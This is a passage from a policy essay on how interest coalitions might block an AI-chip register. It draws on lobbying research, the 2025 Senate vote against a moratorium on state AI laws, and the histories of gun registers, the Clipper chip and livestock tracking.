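In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people who share an interest often fail to act on it, because each would benefit even if someone else did the work. Suppose a register would cost one chip maker $50 million a year in lost sales, and each of two million hobbyists $25 in time and annoyance. The total loss is $50 million in each case. The chip maker would pay for a $5 million lobbying campaign by itself, but no hobbyist has a reason to spend more than $25, and each can hope the others will pay.

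Olson thought large groups mostly get organised by offering their members something besides the shared cause, such as insurance or a magazine. Gun-rights organisations already have paying members, so they can take up a new cause with little extra effort. People who own graphics cards have no equivalent organisation. The fear that a register will spread may make a campaign worthwhile for an association of hobbyists, but someone would have to build that association first.

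Companies have money, but they don't attract much sympathy. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how a group with money and a group with principles can help each other without meeting. His example was the ban on Sunday liquor sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported it because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Politicians could vote for the ban and defend it using only the Baptists' moral argument.

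Yandle was explaining why regulations pass, and some people suspect the same pattern in AI, with makers of closed models wanting licences for their competitors and AI-safety campaigners acting as the Baptists. But opponents of a register can also combine this way, with privacy advocates supplying a principle and chip makers supplying lobbyists. Such an alliance doesn't settle whether the principle is sound, because the Baptists could have been right about drinking even though the bootleggers profited.

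Businesses and advocacy groups sometimes campaign together. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) describes a campaign by telephone companies to abolish a 3 per cent excise tax. The companies paid for all of it, but they recruited consumer groups and organisations representing Mexican-Americans, who had some of the highest long-distance bills in the country. One member of the coalition explained that it had to "put a human face on this". The recruited groups sincerely wanted the tax abolished, but it survived. Drug companies and AIDS activists, who usually fight over prices, succeeded when they jointly asked Congress to fund medicines for people without adequate insurance. Each company contributed $5,000 to that campaign and each activist group $500.

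Both of those coalitions wanted Congress to act, so they needed the agreement of several "veto players", the political scientist George Tsebelis's term for anyone who must agree before a law can change. For an American statute, these are normally the House, the Senate and the president. Even if all three want a chip register, a bill can fail because they disagree about the threshold for registration. For example, the House might accept any threshold between 1,000 and 20,000 chips, while the Senate wants at least 10,000 to protect universities and the president wants 5,000 or fewer to catch smugglers. No threshold would satisfy all three.

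A lobbyist who wants to stop a bill to create a register needs to persuade only one veto player (a person or body whose agreement the bill needs), unless Congress can override a president's veto. Rules that an agency can write itself are harder to stop. The Commerce Department, for example, can often change its export rules without a vote in Congress, so opponents have fewer chances to block them.

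In 1988 the political scientist Paul Sabatier described "advocacy coalitions" of officials, researchers and interest groups who share basic beliefs about a subject and work together for a decade or more. They will compromise on details long before they give up those beliefs. The groups behind the right to compute fit this description fairly well. They think government should have to justify any restriction on computers, so raising a registration threshold from 1,000 chips to 10,000 would probably not win them over. Nvidia and a hobbyist who runs models at home share no such belief, so any alliance between them would probably be short.

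A group's need to keep dealing with officials also affects its willingness to compromise. *The Logic of Brokerage* (Hanegraaff, Pritoni and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of almost 2,000 interest groups in seven European countries. More than 40 per cent of the groups spent time building networks with organizations whose interests conflicted with theirs. Groups that wanted to be regular insiders across many issues did this more, and citizen groups did it less. A chip maker that needs export licences is in a similar position to those insiders, so it may be more willing to bargain over a register than a gun-rights or privacy group.

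### How often existing policy survives

Famous political fights are a poor guide to how often lobbying changes anything, because they are famous partly for their results. Baumgartner and colleagues avoided this bias by asking Washington lobbyists about the most recent issue they had worked on, which produced a list of 98 issues, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

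After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues. After four years, it still had not changed on 58, had changed modestly on 13, and had changed significantly on 27. Opponents of a change almost always formed one side, which in this study means that they wanted the same outcome, whether or not they worked together. On 22 issues, supporters of change split into sides that worked against each other.

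The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on only 52 per cent of the issues the researchers could compare. Rich organisations often had poor allies and rich opponents, so their advantages tended to cancel out. Greater resources did help defenders of existing policy, whose estimated chance of success over two years rose from 76 to 94 per cent when they moved from the 20th to the 80th percentile in relative resources.

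The White House mattered more. Existing policy had an estimated 88 per cent chance of surviving two years if the administration was not pushing for change, but only 29 per cent if it was. That estimate rests on just 12 issues where the administration wanted change, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large. A president who wanted a chip register would be a much more serious problem for its opponents than a well-funded campaign group that wanted one.

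Many proposals in Washington fail because nobody pays attention to them, so these results don't show that opponents defeated all 58 proposals. A register bill that never gets a hearing may also have failed from lack of attention. Wins are rarely final, since lobbying continued on 87 of the 98 issues after the first two years. Significant changes outnumbered modest ones by two to one.

There is better evidence that organised opposition itself matters in state legislatures. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, studied Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, which record the positions that organisations take on each bill. Lobbying against a bill predicted its fate better than lobbying for it. Lobbying did not seem to win committee members' votes, but it strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda. A register's opponents may therefore succeed without any legislator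 voting against it, which makes their influence hard to see in voting records.

### What unlikely allies add

A legislator who hears the same objection from Nvidia and a civil-liberties group may take it more seriously than if it came from two chip makers. Phinney (2017), in *Strange Bedfellows*, found something similar in the years before the 1996 US welfare reform, when groups representing poor people made up for their lack of money by working with a wide range of partners, who pooled different resources and passed information to policymakers.

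Phinney expects groups with unrelated aims to ally when an issue is prominent, its effects are uncertain, and the contest is close enough that one more ally could decide it. The effects of chip registration are uncertain, since nobody has run a register of AI chips on a national scale. Whether the issue is prominent or the contest is close depends on the bill.

*Prioritized Interests*, Lorenz's 2017 dissertation, tested whether bills backed by a wider variety of interests were more likely to get committee consideration, using more than 4,700 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014. For each bill, Lorenz counted the different industries and causes that supported it and subtracted the number that opposed it. Three oil companies would count as one interest, while an oil company, a church group and a union would count as three. A bill that scored about 18 higher on this measure was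 9.3 per cent more likely to get committee consideration, other things equal. Campaign contributions had no reliable effect. Bills with larger supporting coalitions did slightly worse in the dissertation, though Lorenz's 2020 article reported little association with coalition size.

The estimated gain is fairly modest given that it takes eighteen extra interests. Opposition from chip makers, open-source developers, free-market groups, privacy advocates and gun owners would therefore hurt a register's prospects only slightly if their variety were all that mattered. Variety might matter more under divided government, when a bill needs support from both parties. Lorenz found that varied coalitions had more influence in those conditions.

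A varied coalition can also make it easier for legislators to vote no. In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz suggests that this happened with the Republican health bill of 2017. Its opponents came from a much wider range of interests than its supporters, which may have given political cover to the senators who rejected it. A Republican senator might similarly find it easier to oppose a chip register if both gun owners and Nvidia disliked it, but one health bill is too little evidence to tell how often this works.

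*When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) points out that groups working with an unlikely partner must put effort into coordinating and risk their reputations. A privacy group that campaigned with a chip maker might have to explain to its members why it was helping a company whose chips run surveillance systems. Most coalitions therefore stay small. *Interest Group Coalitions in the States* (Newmark and Nownes, 2025), which surveyed more than 2,000 lobbyists in all 50 states, found that coalitions tended to have ten groups or fewer.

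Partisanship also makes these coalitions harder to form. Research described in The Monkey Cage's *Interest Groups and Strange Bedfellows* (2009) found that American interest groups divided along party lines in elections but worked across them on legislation. More recently, the political scientist Jesse Crosson told Grossmann (2025), in *Counterproductive interest group polarization*, that groups have been taking positions outside their expertise to support their party's side. If that continues, a left-leaning privacy group may hesitate to join a campaign with gun owners, though the two could still lobby separately against the same register.

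Diversity seems to help coalitions influence agencies too. In *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, Dwidar (2021) examined comments that organisations co-signed on nearly 350 proposed federal rules. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of different kinds of organisation, but not from coalitions distinguished mainly by being bipartisan. Coalitions had more influence when few others were paying attention. If Congress mandated a register and left the details to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the same opponents could try again there with less publicity.

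### Counting to 41 in the Senate

Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so 41 can stop one. Suppose chip makers can persuade 18 senators to oppose a register, open-source developers can persuade 15, and privacy and gun-rights groups can together persuade 14. That makes 47, but four senators are counted twice, so the total is 43. The sponsor has at most 57 votes and the bill fails, although no group came close to 41 alone.

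Now the sponsor exempts anyone who owns fewer than 1,000 chips and anyone who releases an open-weight model. The developers stop lobbying. Three of their 15 senators still oppose the bill because they also listen to the chip makers, but the other 12 change sides. The opposition falls from 43 to 31, and the sponsor can get 69 votes.

The sponsor needed to win over only three of the 43 opponents, so even a small concession might have worked. The opponents could protect themselves by promising to reject any exemption that didn't satisfy all of them, though they might not keep the promise.

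A register is harder to block when it is attached to a must-pass bill. Suppose the sponsor adds the original register, without exemptions, to the annual defence authorisation. Twenty-five of the 43 opponents decide that they can't vote against the defence bill just to stop a chip register, which leaves 18. The 43 votes that could block a separate bill are also too few to remove the register by amendment, which takes a majority of the senators voting, normally 51, and sometimes 60.

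The opponents would still have a chance to block the register when senior members of the House and Senate armed services committees privately negotiate the final text of the defence bill. These members can drop a disputed section to avoid trouble, so one hostile committee leader could have more influence at that stage than a dozen ordinary senators.

A few members can also gain unusual power over a must-pass bill if its sponsors have no votes to spare, as supporters of a national ban on state AI laws learned in 2025.

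### The defeat of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

The House had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The Senate was considering the bill under a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes most provisions unrelated to the budget. Its version would therefore have denied states that regulated AI access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to *Senate strikes controversial AI provision from big beautiful bill*.

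The moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and the White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

Opponents of the moratorium on state AI regulation had different reasons for wanting it removed. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reported that a few Republicans worried about deepfakes, jobs and the rights of state governments. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican member of the House, celebrated the result with the words "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now". Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, told CNN (2025) that Congress would not "sell out our kids and local communities" to enrich technology billionaires. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat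 on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted states to stay free to fight robocalls and deepfakes, according to the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the push for the moratorium in the Senate, tried to divide its opponents by making a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who worried about losing state laws on children's safety and consumer privacy. The deal would have shortened the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted certain state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Cantwell said the compromise "does nothing to protect kids or consumers", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to remove the moratorium.

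The Senate passed their amendment by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it. The margin exaggerates the opposition to the provision, because even Cruz voted to remove his own provision once he had lost. All 47 Democrats and independents opposed it, so four Republicans were enough to make a majority. Republican leaders also could not risk losing many votes on the larger bill, which passed later that day by 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie.

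The vote shows that left and right can combine on AI, and that a concession can fail to separate them. But this alliance was defending regulation. States already had the power to pass AI laws, so supporters of those laws were protecting the status quo, which gave them an advantage. EPIC, a privacy organisation, thanked senators of both parties in *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Free-market critics of AI regulation lost, and Reason lamented in *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* that nearly 100 state AI laws would remain in force.

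A fight over a chip register would divide these groups differently than the 2025 moratorium fight did. Free-market groups would oppose the register, and so might some privacy organisations that were on the other side in 2025. Markey and Cantwell both want federal AI rules, so the register's sponsor might hope to win their support. The moratorium vote is therefore weak evidence that a broad alliance would form against registration.

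### Six conditions for blocking a register

Coalition theory and the lobbying research suggest that opponents are most likely to block a register under six conditions:

1. Opponents need only preserve the status quo. This is true when someone proposes a new register, but not when opponents are trying to repeal one that already exists.

2. Many ordinary people expect that they will have to register. They may have misread the bill, but their representatives will hear from them anyway. This matters most if they already belong to an organisation that can alert them.

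3. No exemption has split the opponents. Either the sponsor has not offered one, or the opponents have refused it, as they did with the five-year moratorium.

4. The scheme's workability is in doubt. A legislator who shares the sponsor's aim can then still vote no. Baumgartner and colleagues describe the reverse case, a rule to reduce sulphur in petrol. The evidence that it would cut harmful emissions was so strong that oil refiners had trouble arguing against it.

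5. No recent event has made inaction costly. After a mass shooting or a serious AI accident, a legislator who votes no may have to explain that vote to frightened constituents.

6. The measure must stand alone or depend on reluctant implementers. Opponents can attack a separate bill directly. If it passes, they can still hope that agencies, local officials or companies will not carry it out, much as federal agencies mostly ignored Roosevelt's order to use Social Security numbers for 18 years.

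If this explanation is right, registers should usually fail where most of these conditions hold and survive where most do not. A register that passed and worked despite all six conditions would be strong evidence against it. A single condition may not decide the outcome. The moratorium, for example, failed even though it was part of a bill that Republican leaders felt they had to pass.

The conditions also overlap. Exempting small owners can both split the opposition and reassure ordinary people, so one concession may remove two conditions. Simply counting conditions will make such a case look more one-sided than it was.

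The list of six conditions leaves out presidential support, though it was one of the best predictors of change in the study by Baumgartner and colleagues. In a parliamentary system, the government usually proposes the register, so its support can't explain why some registers succeed and others fail. In the United States, a president's support might get a register passed even when the six conditions predict failure.

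## Fights over firearm registration

Firearm registration is the longest test of these conditions. Governments in the United States, Canada and New Zealand have tried to register ordinary gun owners, and organised owners have resisted each time. American owners mostly won, while Canadian owners lost in 1995 and won in 2012. New Zealand's owners are still entering their guns in a register that opened in 2023.

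### Handguns and the register of 1934

In 1934 the US Justice Department asked Congress to tax and register machine guns, sawed-off shotguns, silencers, pistols and revolvers. Yeager writes in *Interwar Gun Control*, an article hostile to the gun lobby, that the National Rifle Association (NRA) urged its members to write to Congress against the bill. According to Yeager, the NRA's letter wrongly claimed that the tax would apply to all hunting rifles and shotguns. *The NRA was There*, the NRA's own account in America's 1st Freedom, also credits the letters with changing the bill. The NRA's Milton Reckord told Congress that people would ignore the law as they had ignored Prohibition, and that it would "legislate 15 million sportsmen into criminals".

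A House committee removed handguns from the bill that became the National Firearms Act. In its report, reprinted in the Senate Finance Committee's *Taxation and Regulation of Firearms* (1934), the committee accepted that a citizen might want a pistol for protection, but saw no reason for anyone except a law officer to have a machine gun. The act gave owners of the weapons it still covered 60 days to register them.

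Dropping handguns removed most of the likely opposition. It also went against public opinion, at least as measured soon afterwards. In a 1938 Gallup poll, 79 per cent of respondents favoured registering all pistols and revolvers.

### A ban written in advance

President Lyndon Johnson tried again in 1968, after the murders of Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy. He asked Congress to require that every gun be registered and every owner licensed. The NRA again asked its members, then numbering nearly a million, to write to Congress. Congress passed the Gun Control Act without either measure, and Johnson blamed "a powerful lobby" when he signed it.

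The Act left sales records with the dealers. When police recover a gun from a crime, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) asks the manufacturer where it went, then uses sales records to trace it to the dealer and the first buyer. In 1978 ATF proposed to speed this up by having dealers report their sales every quarter, without the buyers' names. It received more than 300,000 comments, mostly hostile. Congress cut $4.2 million from ATF's budget, roughly what the plan would have cost, and barred the agency from spending money on centralising dealers' records. Congress renewed that bar every year until making it permanent in the 2012 budget.

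The Firearms Owners' Protection Act of 1986 imposed a broader ban. NRA members who wanted the organisation to fight harder in politics had taken control of it in 1977. When the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee refused to advance the bill, its supporters collected signatures from a majority of the House to force a vote. Police organisations lobbied against the bill, but the House passed it by 292 to 130.

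Section 926(a) of the U.S. Code's *Rules and regulations* (2018) forbids any new rule that would establish "any system of registration of firearms, firearms owners, or firearms transactions". It also forbids rules that would move dealers' required records to a government facility. The ban restricts regulations, so Congress could still create a register by passing another law, and states can keep their own, as Hawaii does. But a president can no longer create a federal register through an agency. The proposal has to pass the Senate, where 41 opponents can block it.

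Gun-control supporters accepted similar limits in 1993 to get background checks on buyers. The Brady Act barred the government from using the checks to build a register and required it to destroy the records of approved sales. The FBI at first kept those records for six months to audit the system. The NRA sued and lost, but Congress later cut the period to 24 hours through a spending bill. Records of unresolved checks stay on file for about three months.

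### Allies who did not own guns

For decades the opponents of registration were mostly gun owners, the firearms industry and the politicians who represented them. Civil-liberties groups had little to do with the early campaigns, but in 2013 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) warned that a Senate bill to extend background checks to private sales could leave the government with records it might use for other purposes.

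Senators Joe Manchin and Pat Toomey wrote a compromise on background checks that threatened officials with up to 15 years in prison for building a gun register. It got 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed. Many gun-rights advocates thought the ban on a register would be worthless. Hot Air's *Overpowered By Data* gives the usual reasoning, that the government needs a paper trail for the gun to tell whether a private sale involved a check. That is too strong, since police can catch some illegal sellers with undercover purchases, but a law without records would be hard to enforce.

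A few months later the NRA supported an ACLU lawsuit against the National Security Agency's bulk collection of telephone records, arguing that the records could reveal who owned guns. The two organisations disagreed about gun control and formed no lasting alliance, but both feared that government lists would be used beyond their original purpose. A similar partnership against a chip register is plausible.

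Fifteen states, including Kansas, joined gun-rights groups in a successful challenge to the federal firearm register created in 1934, according to the Kansas Attorney General's *Kobach court win ends registration of firearm suppressors* (2026).

### How the 1934 register lost its legal basis

Congress based the National Firearms Act on its power to tax, charging $200 each time someone made or transferred a listed weapon. The 2025 tax and spending bill, which briefly included the moratorium on state AI laws, cut the tax to zero for silencers and short-barrelled guns. Plaintiffs argued that registration had no constitutional basis without the tax, and a federal judge in Texas agreed in August 2026 (Diaz, 2026, *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision*).

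The ruling covered only the plaintiffs, but the Justice Department did not appeal. On 9 October, the department stopped enforcing the requirement for these weapons nationwide, except in about 15 states whose own laws require federal registration, according to *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns* (Richer, 2026). Owners of machine guns must still register, and buyers of the other weapons must still pass a background check at a dealer.

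Part of a register that had lasted 92 years stopped working, although Congress never voted to abolish it. A chip register might be similarly vulnerable if it were based on a power meant for something else, such as the power to demand information under the Defense Production Act.

### A billion pictures of sales forms

A US gun dealer that closes without a successor must send its sales records to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). By June 2025 ATF held about 1.3 billion images of such records and was receiving another 6.8 million records a month, according to its *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026). The sales forms give the buyer's name and address and the gun's serial number. ATF uses the forms to trace guns but says nobody can search the images by name. Its director said in 2024 that the agency had paid to have the search function removed from its copy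 of Adobe Acrobat.

Gun-rights groups call ATF's collection of closed dealers' records an illegal register. ATF replies that Congress ordered dealers to hand over the records. Both sides can cite a 2016 audit by the GAO, Congress's audit office, which found that the images of these records complied with the law but that ATF had broken the spending ban in other record systems.

The collection grew faster after 2022, when ATF stopped letting dealers destroy records after 20 years. In May 2026 ATF proposed that dealers and the agency itself keep records for only 20 or 30 years. About 500 million of the agency's images were more than 20 years old. Gun Owners of America, which campaigns to the right of the NRA, called the plan a "step in the right direction" but inadequate, according to Bearing Arms' *GOA Argues ATF's Record Rules Barely a Good Start* (2026). Everytown, a gun-control group, objected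 in its *Comment on Proposed Rule on “Firearm Records Retention Periods”* (2026) that police need the old records. About 50,000 of the 464,000 successful traces in the 2024 financial year relied on records more than 20 years old, so deleting such records would deprive some investigations of a lead.

### Whether AI could rebuild a register

Removing a search function may no longer stop ATF from searching the images. In *Congress Banned a Gun Registry; AI Inference May Render the Prohibition Obsolete*, a law student's paper published by the University of Wyoming's Firearms Research Center, Schlangen (2026) points out that current AI models can read a scanned form directly. If reading each image cost a tenth of a cent, ATF could process all 1.3 billion for $1.3 million. It could then combine the results with reports of people who bought several handguns at once, past trace records, and images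 of bullets and shell casings.

Schlangen describes three abilities that would amount to a register:

- entering a person's name and getting the guns that person probably owns
- listing the probable gun owners in an area
- going from a particular gun to its probable owner without the usual tracing process

Schlangen proposes that courts treat any system that can do one of these reliably and on a large scale as a banned register, however it stores the data. The paper reports no public evidence that ATF is doing this. But White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said in 2025 that the government would eventually feed all its data into AI models, and he mentioned no exception for gun records.

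Searching by name is the clearest problem, and the permanent spending ban already bars ATF from retrieving closed dealers' records that way. Listing a town's gun owners would defeat the purpose of section 926(a) almost as clearly. But the test is too strict on tracing, because Congress allows ATF to find a gun's first buyer, and doing so faster does not obviously create a register.

The results would also be incomplete, because closed dealers' records omit many sales by current dealers and usually don't show whether the buyer later sold the gun privately. Schlangen replies that police could still use an inaccurate list to decide whom to watch. In 2000, an appeals court allowed the FBI to keep background check records for six months, partly because they were too incomplete to be a register, but that reasoning is harder to apply to records covering decades of sales.

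A law banning a chip register might likewise fail to stop officials from compiling a list of large data centres from other records. Opponents who want to prevent this would need to restrict what the government may infer as well as what it may collect.

### Canada's long-gun register

Canada had registered handguns since 1934. After a gunman murdered 14 women at a Montreal engineering school in 1989, campaigners pressed for stricter laws, and in 1995 the Liberal government extended registration to ordinary rifles and shotguns. It told Parliament that the programme would cost C$119 million and that fees would cover all but C$2 million. In 2002 the Auditor General reported that the cost would pass C$1 billion by 2005, while fees would bring in about C$140 million.

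The billion dollars also paid for licensing owners, so it overstates the cost of the register alone. Officials had to process forms from about two million people, and several provinces refused to administer the law, leaving more work for the federal government. Once the system was running, registering long guns was much cheaper. Police estimated that ending it would save between C$1 million and C$4 million a year.

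Owners registered about 7 million guns. The government had estimated a total of about 8 million, but critics thought there were many more, so nobody could be sure how many people had complied. Several provinces said they would not prosecute owners who failed to register a rifle. From 2006, a Conservative government protected many of these owners with an amnesty.

Police chiefs defended the register, and officers checked it more than 10,000 times a day. Many of those checks ran automatically whenever an officer looked up a name or address, so the total is a poor measure of how often the register helped. It did help in some cases, such as after a man killed four police officers in Alberta in 2005, when a registered rifle found at the scene led investigators to two men who had assisted him.

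Evidence that the register saved lives is mixed. Étienne Blais and colleagues (2011) linked the 1995 law to fewer homicides with long guns. Caillin Langmann (2012) found no clear effect of Canadian gun laws on homicide between 1974 and 2008. Gun deaths were already falling before 1995, and the law introduced new licensing checks as well as the register, so their effects are hard to separate.

The register's opponents included groups with interests beyond gun ownership. The Canadian Taxpayers Federation attacked the cost, and Nunavut Tunngavik, an Inuit organisation, sued to protect treaty rights to hunt. In 2010, Parliament voted 153 to 151 to keep the register, after the Liberals and New Democrats offered to soften the penalties and enough rural members changed sides. The Conservatives won a majority the following year and abolished it in April 2012.

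They also ordered officials to destroy the records. Quebec wanted to keep its share of them but lost 5–4 in the Supreme Court in 2015, and then built its own register. Destroying the records meant that a later federal government that wanted a registry would have to pay most of the cost again.

### New Zealand tries a second time

New Zealand's police kept a register of long guns from the 1920s until 1983, when they gave it up as too inaccurate to be useful and concentrated on licensing owners. In March 2019, a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Parliament banned most semi-automatic guns within weeks, and in June 2020 it voted 63 to 57 to create a new register.

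New Zealand First, a governing party with many rural supporters, voted for the bill after winning changes, including special permits for farmers who shoot pests. The Council of Licensed Firearms Owners opposed it, and its former spokeswoman, Nicole McKee, entered Parliament that year for ACT, a small free-market party.

The register opened in June 2023. Owners must enter their guns by August 2028, or sooner if they buy or sell one, and they have already entered several hundred thousand. McKee, who opposed the register, became the minister responsible for gun law after the 2023 election and began a review of it. She could not abolish it without her coalition partners, and in 2025 the Cabinet decided to keep it. ACT formally recorded its disagreement.

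### Whether registration leads to confiscation

*Written Testimony* (Pratt, 2026), submitted to a US Senate committee for Gun Owners of America, includes a section called "Registration to Confiscation". Confiscation has sometimes followed registration. New York City began requiring people to register rifles and shotguns in 1967. After it banned certain semi-automatics in 1991, police wrote to the registered owners telling them to surrender the guns, disable them or take them out of the city. Britain banned most handguns in 1997 after a school massacre in Dunblane. Police already had records of who owned them, and owners handed in about 162,000. In 1938 Nazi police used older gun records to help disarm Jews, a case that gun-rights writers often cite.

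Governments have also collected guns without a full register. Australia bought back about 650,000 after a massacre in 1996, although New South Wales, Queensland and Tasmania had no general register of rifles. New Zealand collected more than 50,000 in 2019, before its new register existed. Police had records for only a small class of guns, so officials could not tell how many banned ones people had kept. A register would have made the collection more thorough, but Parliament ordered it because of a massacre in New Zealand earlier that year.

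Registers have also lasted for decades without mass confiscation, although the rules often tightened. The 1986 American law that banned a general gun register also banned the sale of new machine guns to civilians, but owners of registered ones could keep them. Canada's 1995 law prohibited more than half a million small handguns but let registered owners keep theirs. Canada froze handgun sales in 2022.

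Registered gun owners are more likely to face a freeze on new purchases or tighter conditions on use than to have their guns seized. The same is probably true of chip owners.

### What chips lack

The US Constitution protects a right to own guns but does not clearly protect a right to own chips. This difference matters more in politics than in court. A federal appeals court upheld basic handgun registration in Washington, DC, in 2011, but gun owners can still describe a new registration form as an attack on a right that most Americans know about.

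A register of large data centres would also cover far fewer owners than a gun register. It might list a few hundred companies, whereas about a third of American adults say they own a gun. Canada's trouble registering two million gun owners is therefore a weak guide to what a data-centre register would cost, though a better guide to the cost of one that covered home computers.

The NRA also had decades to build its membership before its biggest victories. Chip makers could pay for a campaign, but without a similar membership, they would struggle to get thousands of worried voters in every rural district to write letters.

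### The conditions in each country

The table applies the six conditions to the main decisions. "Disputed" means critics questioned whether the register would work but had not convinced most legislators.

| Condition | US, 1934 | US, 1968 | Canada, 1995 | Canada, 2012 | New Zealand, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents defend the status quo | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Many ordinary people expect to register | Until handguns came out | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
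| No exemption has split the opponents | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Workability is in doubt | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Disputed |
| No recent event makes inaction costly | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Stands alone or relies on reluctant implementers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Passed without handguns | Blocked | Passed | Abolished | Passed |

The United States in 1968 and Canada in 1995 have the same entries, but Congress rejected registration and Canada's Parliament passed it. President Johnson had to persuade members of Congress who could ignore him, while Canada's government had a majority and could discipline its own members. Canadian opponents got the long-gun registry abolished in 2012, even though this required changing the law, because their allies controlled Parliament by then.

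## Fights over encryption, livestock, drones, identity cards and company ownership

Gun owners could cite a constitutional right and had a large organisation to defend it, but most opponents of other American registers had neither. Between 1993 and 2026, federal schemes to record encryption keys, farms, drones, drivers and company owners each met organised resistance, often from groups that rarely worked together. Opponents beat two schemes before they became compulsory nationwide and a third in court. They delayed or severely weakened the other two after Congress passed them. Some of these victories lasted much longer than others.

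### The Clipper chip

The Clinton White House authorised the Clipper chip in April 1993 and made it a federal standard in February 1994, according to MIT OpenCourseWare (2005). The chip encrypted phone calls, but the US government would keep a copy of every chip's key, split between two federal agencies. Investigators with legal authority to tap a phone could obtain both halves. This arrangement was called key escrow. Buyers had no form to fill in, because the government would have the keys before the chips went on sale. Buying one was also voluntary, but the government hoped that its own orders would make Clipper phones cheap enough to become the norm.

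Privacy advocates disliked the government holding the keys to private conversations, and many suspected that a voluntary chip would later become compulsory. Companies worried about exports, since foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone whose calls the U.S. government could decrypt. EFF told Congress that the policy would not even meet the needs of the police and intelligence agencies.

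The opponents' formal coalition, the Digital Privacy and Security Working Group, had more than 50 members from industry and advocacy groups and wrote to President Clinton in December 1993, according to a message from McCandlish (1993) of EFF. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) ran its own campaign, which Banisar (1994) announced three days after the White House endorsed the standard. CPSR's petition passed 10,000 signatures within days. More than 50,000 people eventually responded to it, according to EPIC. CPSR (1994) reported that the conservative columnist William Safire had also attacked the chip. The government's own advisory board on computer security passed two critical resolutions.

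In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a way around the escrow system. With each encrypted message, a Clipper chip sent a short block of data that identified the stored key investigators would need. The receiving chip would not work unless this block contained a valid checksum, a number used to detect errors. The checksum was only 16 bits long, so about one in 65,536 random blocks would pass. Blaze's test equipment took around 42 minutes on average to find one. The chips would then encrypt as usual, but the block would be useless to investigators.

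A delay of 42 minutes made the trick impractical for most phone calls, though someone sending a file could wait. The discovery mattered more politically, because people who had no objection to the government holding keys could now doubt that the keys would help it catch anyone willing to work around the system.

Few people outside government bought Clipper phones. Officials tried again in 1995 and 1996 with plans for approved private companies to hold the keys, but these failed as well. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, an academic study of the policy's failure, lists four common explanations:

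- encryption knowledge spread among the public
- opponents challenged the encryption rules in court
- the White House and Congress disagreed
- companies feared losing business abroad

The study notes that earlier research barely assesses how much each contributed. It quotes a claim that the White House withdrew Clipper because Congress would otherwise have killed it by passing the SAFE bill, which would have loosened encryption rules. This claim may exaggerate the threat from Congress, since the bill never became law.

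The alliance was less united on a related law, passed by Congress in October 1994, that required phone companies to build networks police could tap. EFF helped negotiate the law, which left out internet services, while EPIC campaigned against it. In 2005 regulators extended the law to broadband and internet phone companies. Anyone who distrusts an exemption for small chip owners could point out that the internet exemption lasted only eleven years.

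Clipper's opponents had most of the six conditions in their favour. They were defending the status quo, and Clipper depended on reluctant manufacturers and customers. Terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center seven weeks before Clipper's launch, but investigators found them through an identification number on a piece of their rented van, so the case, if anything, supported vehicle registration more than Clipper. Critics of tracking AI chips still cite Clipper, although a chip's location reveals much less than the key to someone's conversations.

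### Registering every farm with a single animal

In December 2003 officials found mad cow disease in a cow in Washington State. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) was already planning a National Animal Identification System (NAIS) to trace sick animals quickly, and the discovery gave it a reason to hurry. Under its April 2005 draft, every place that kept even one farm animal, including back yards and fairgrounds, would get a seven-digit number, according to Mother Earth News' *Truth About National Animal ID Plan*. Owners would also register individual animals, and the system would track their movements.

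USDA had good reasons to want to trace animals. The chairman of the House Agriculture Committee said in 2009 that an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease could cost the cattle industry $30 billion to $100 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Animal Identification and Traceability*. The pork and poultry industries supported a compulsory system, which would also have been less work for them than for small farmers. A company that kept thousands of chickens together from hatching to slaughter could use one number for the whole group, while a small farmer who bought and sold animals individually would have to tag each one. Small farmers therefore objected to NAIS for much the same reason that start-ups object to AI licences.

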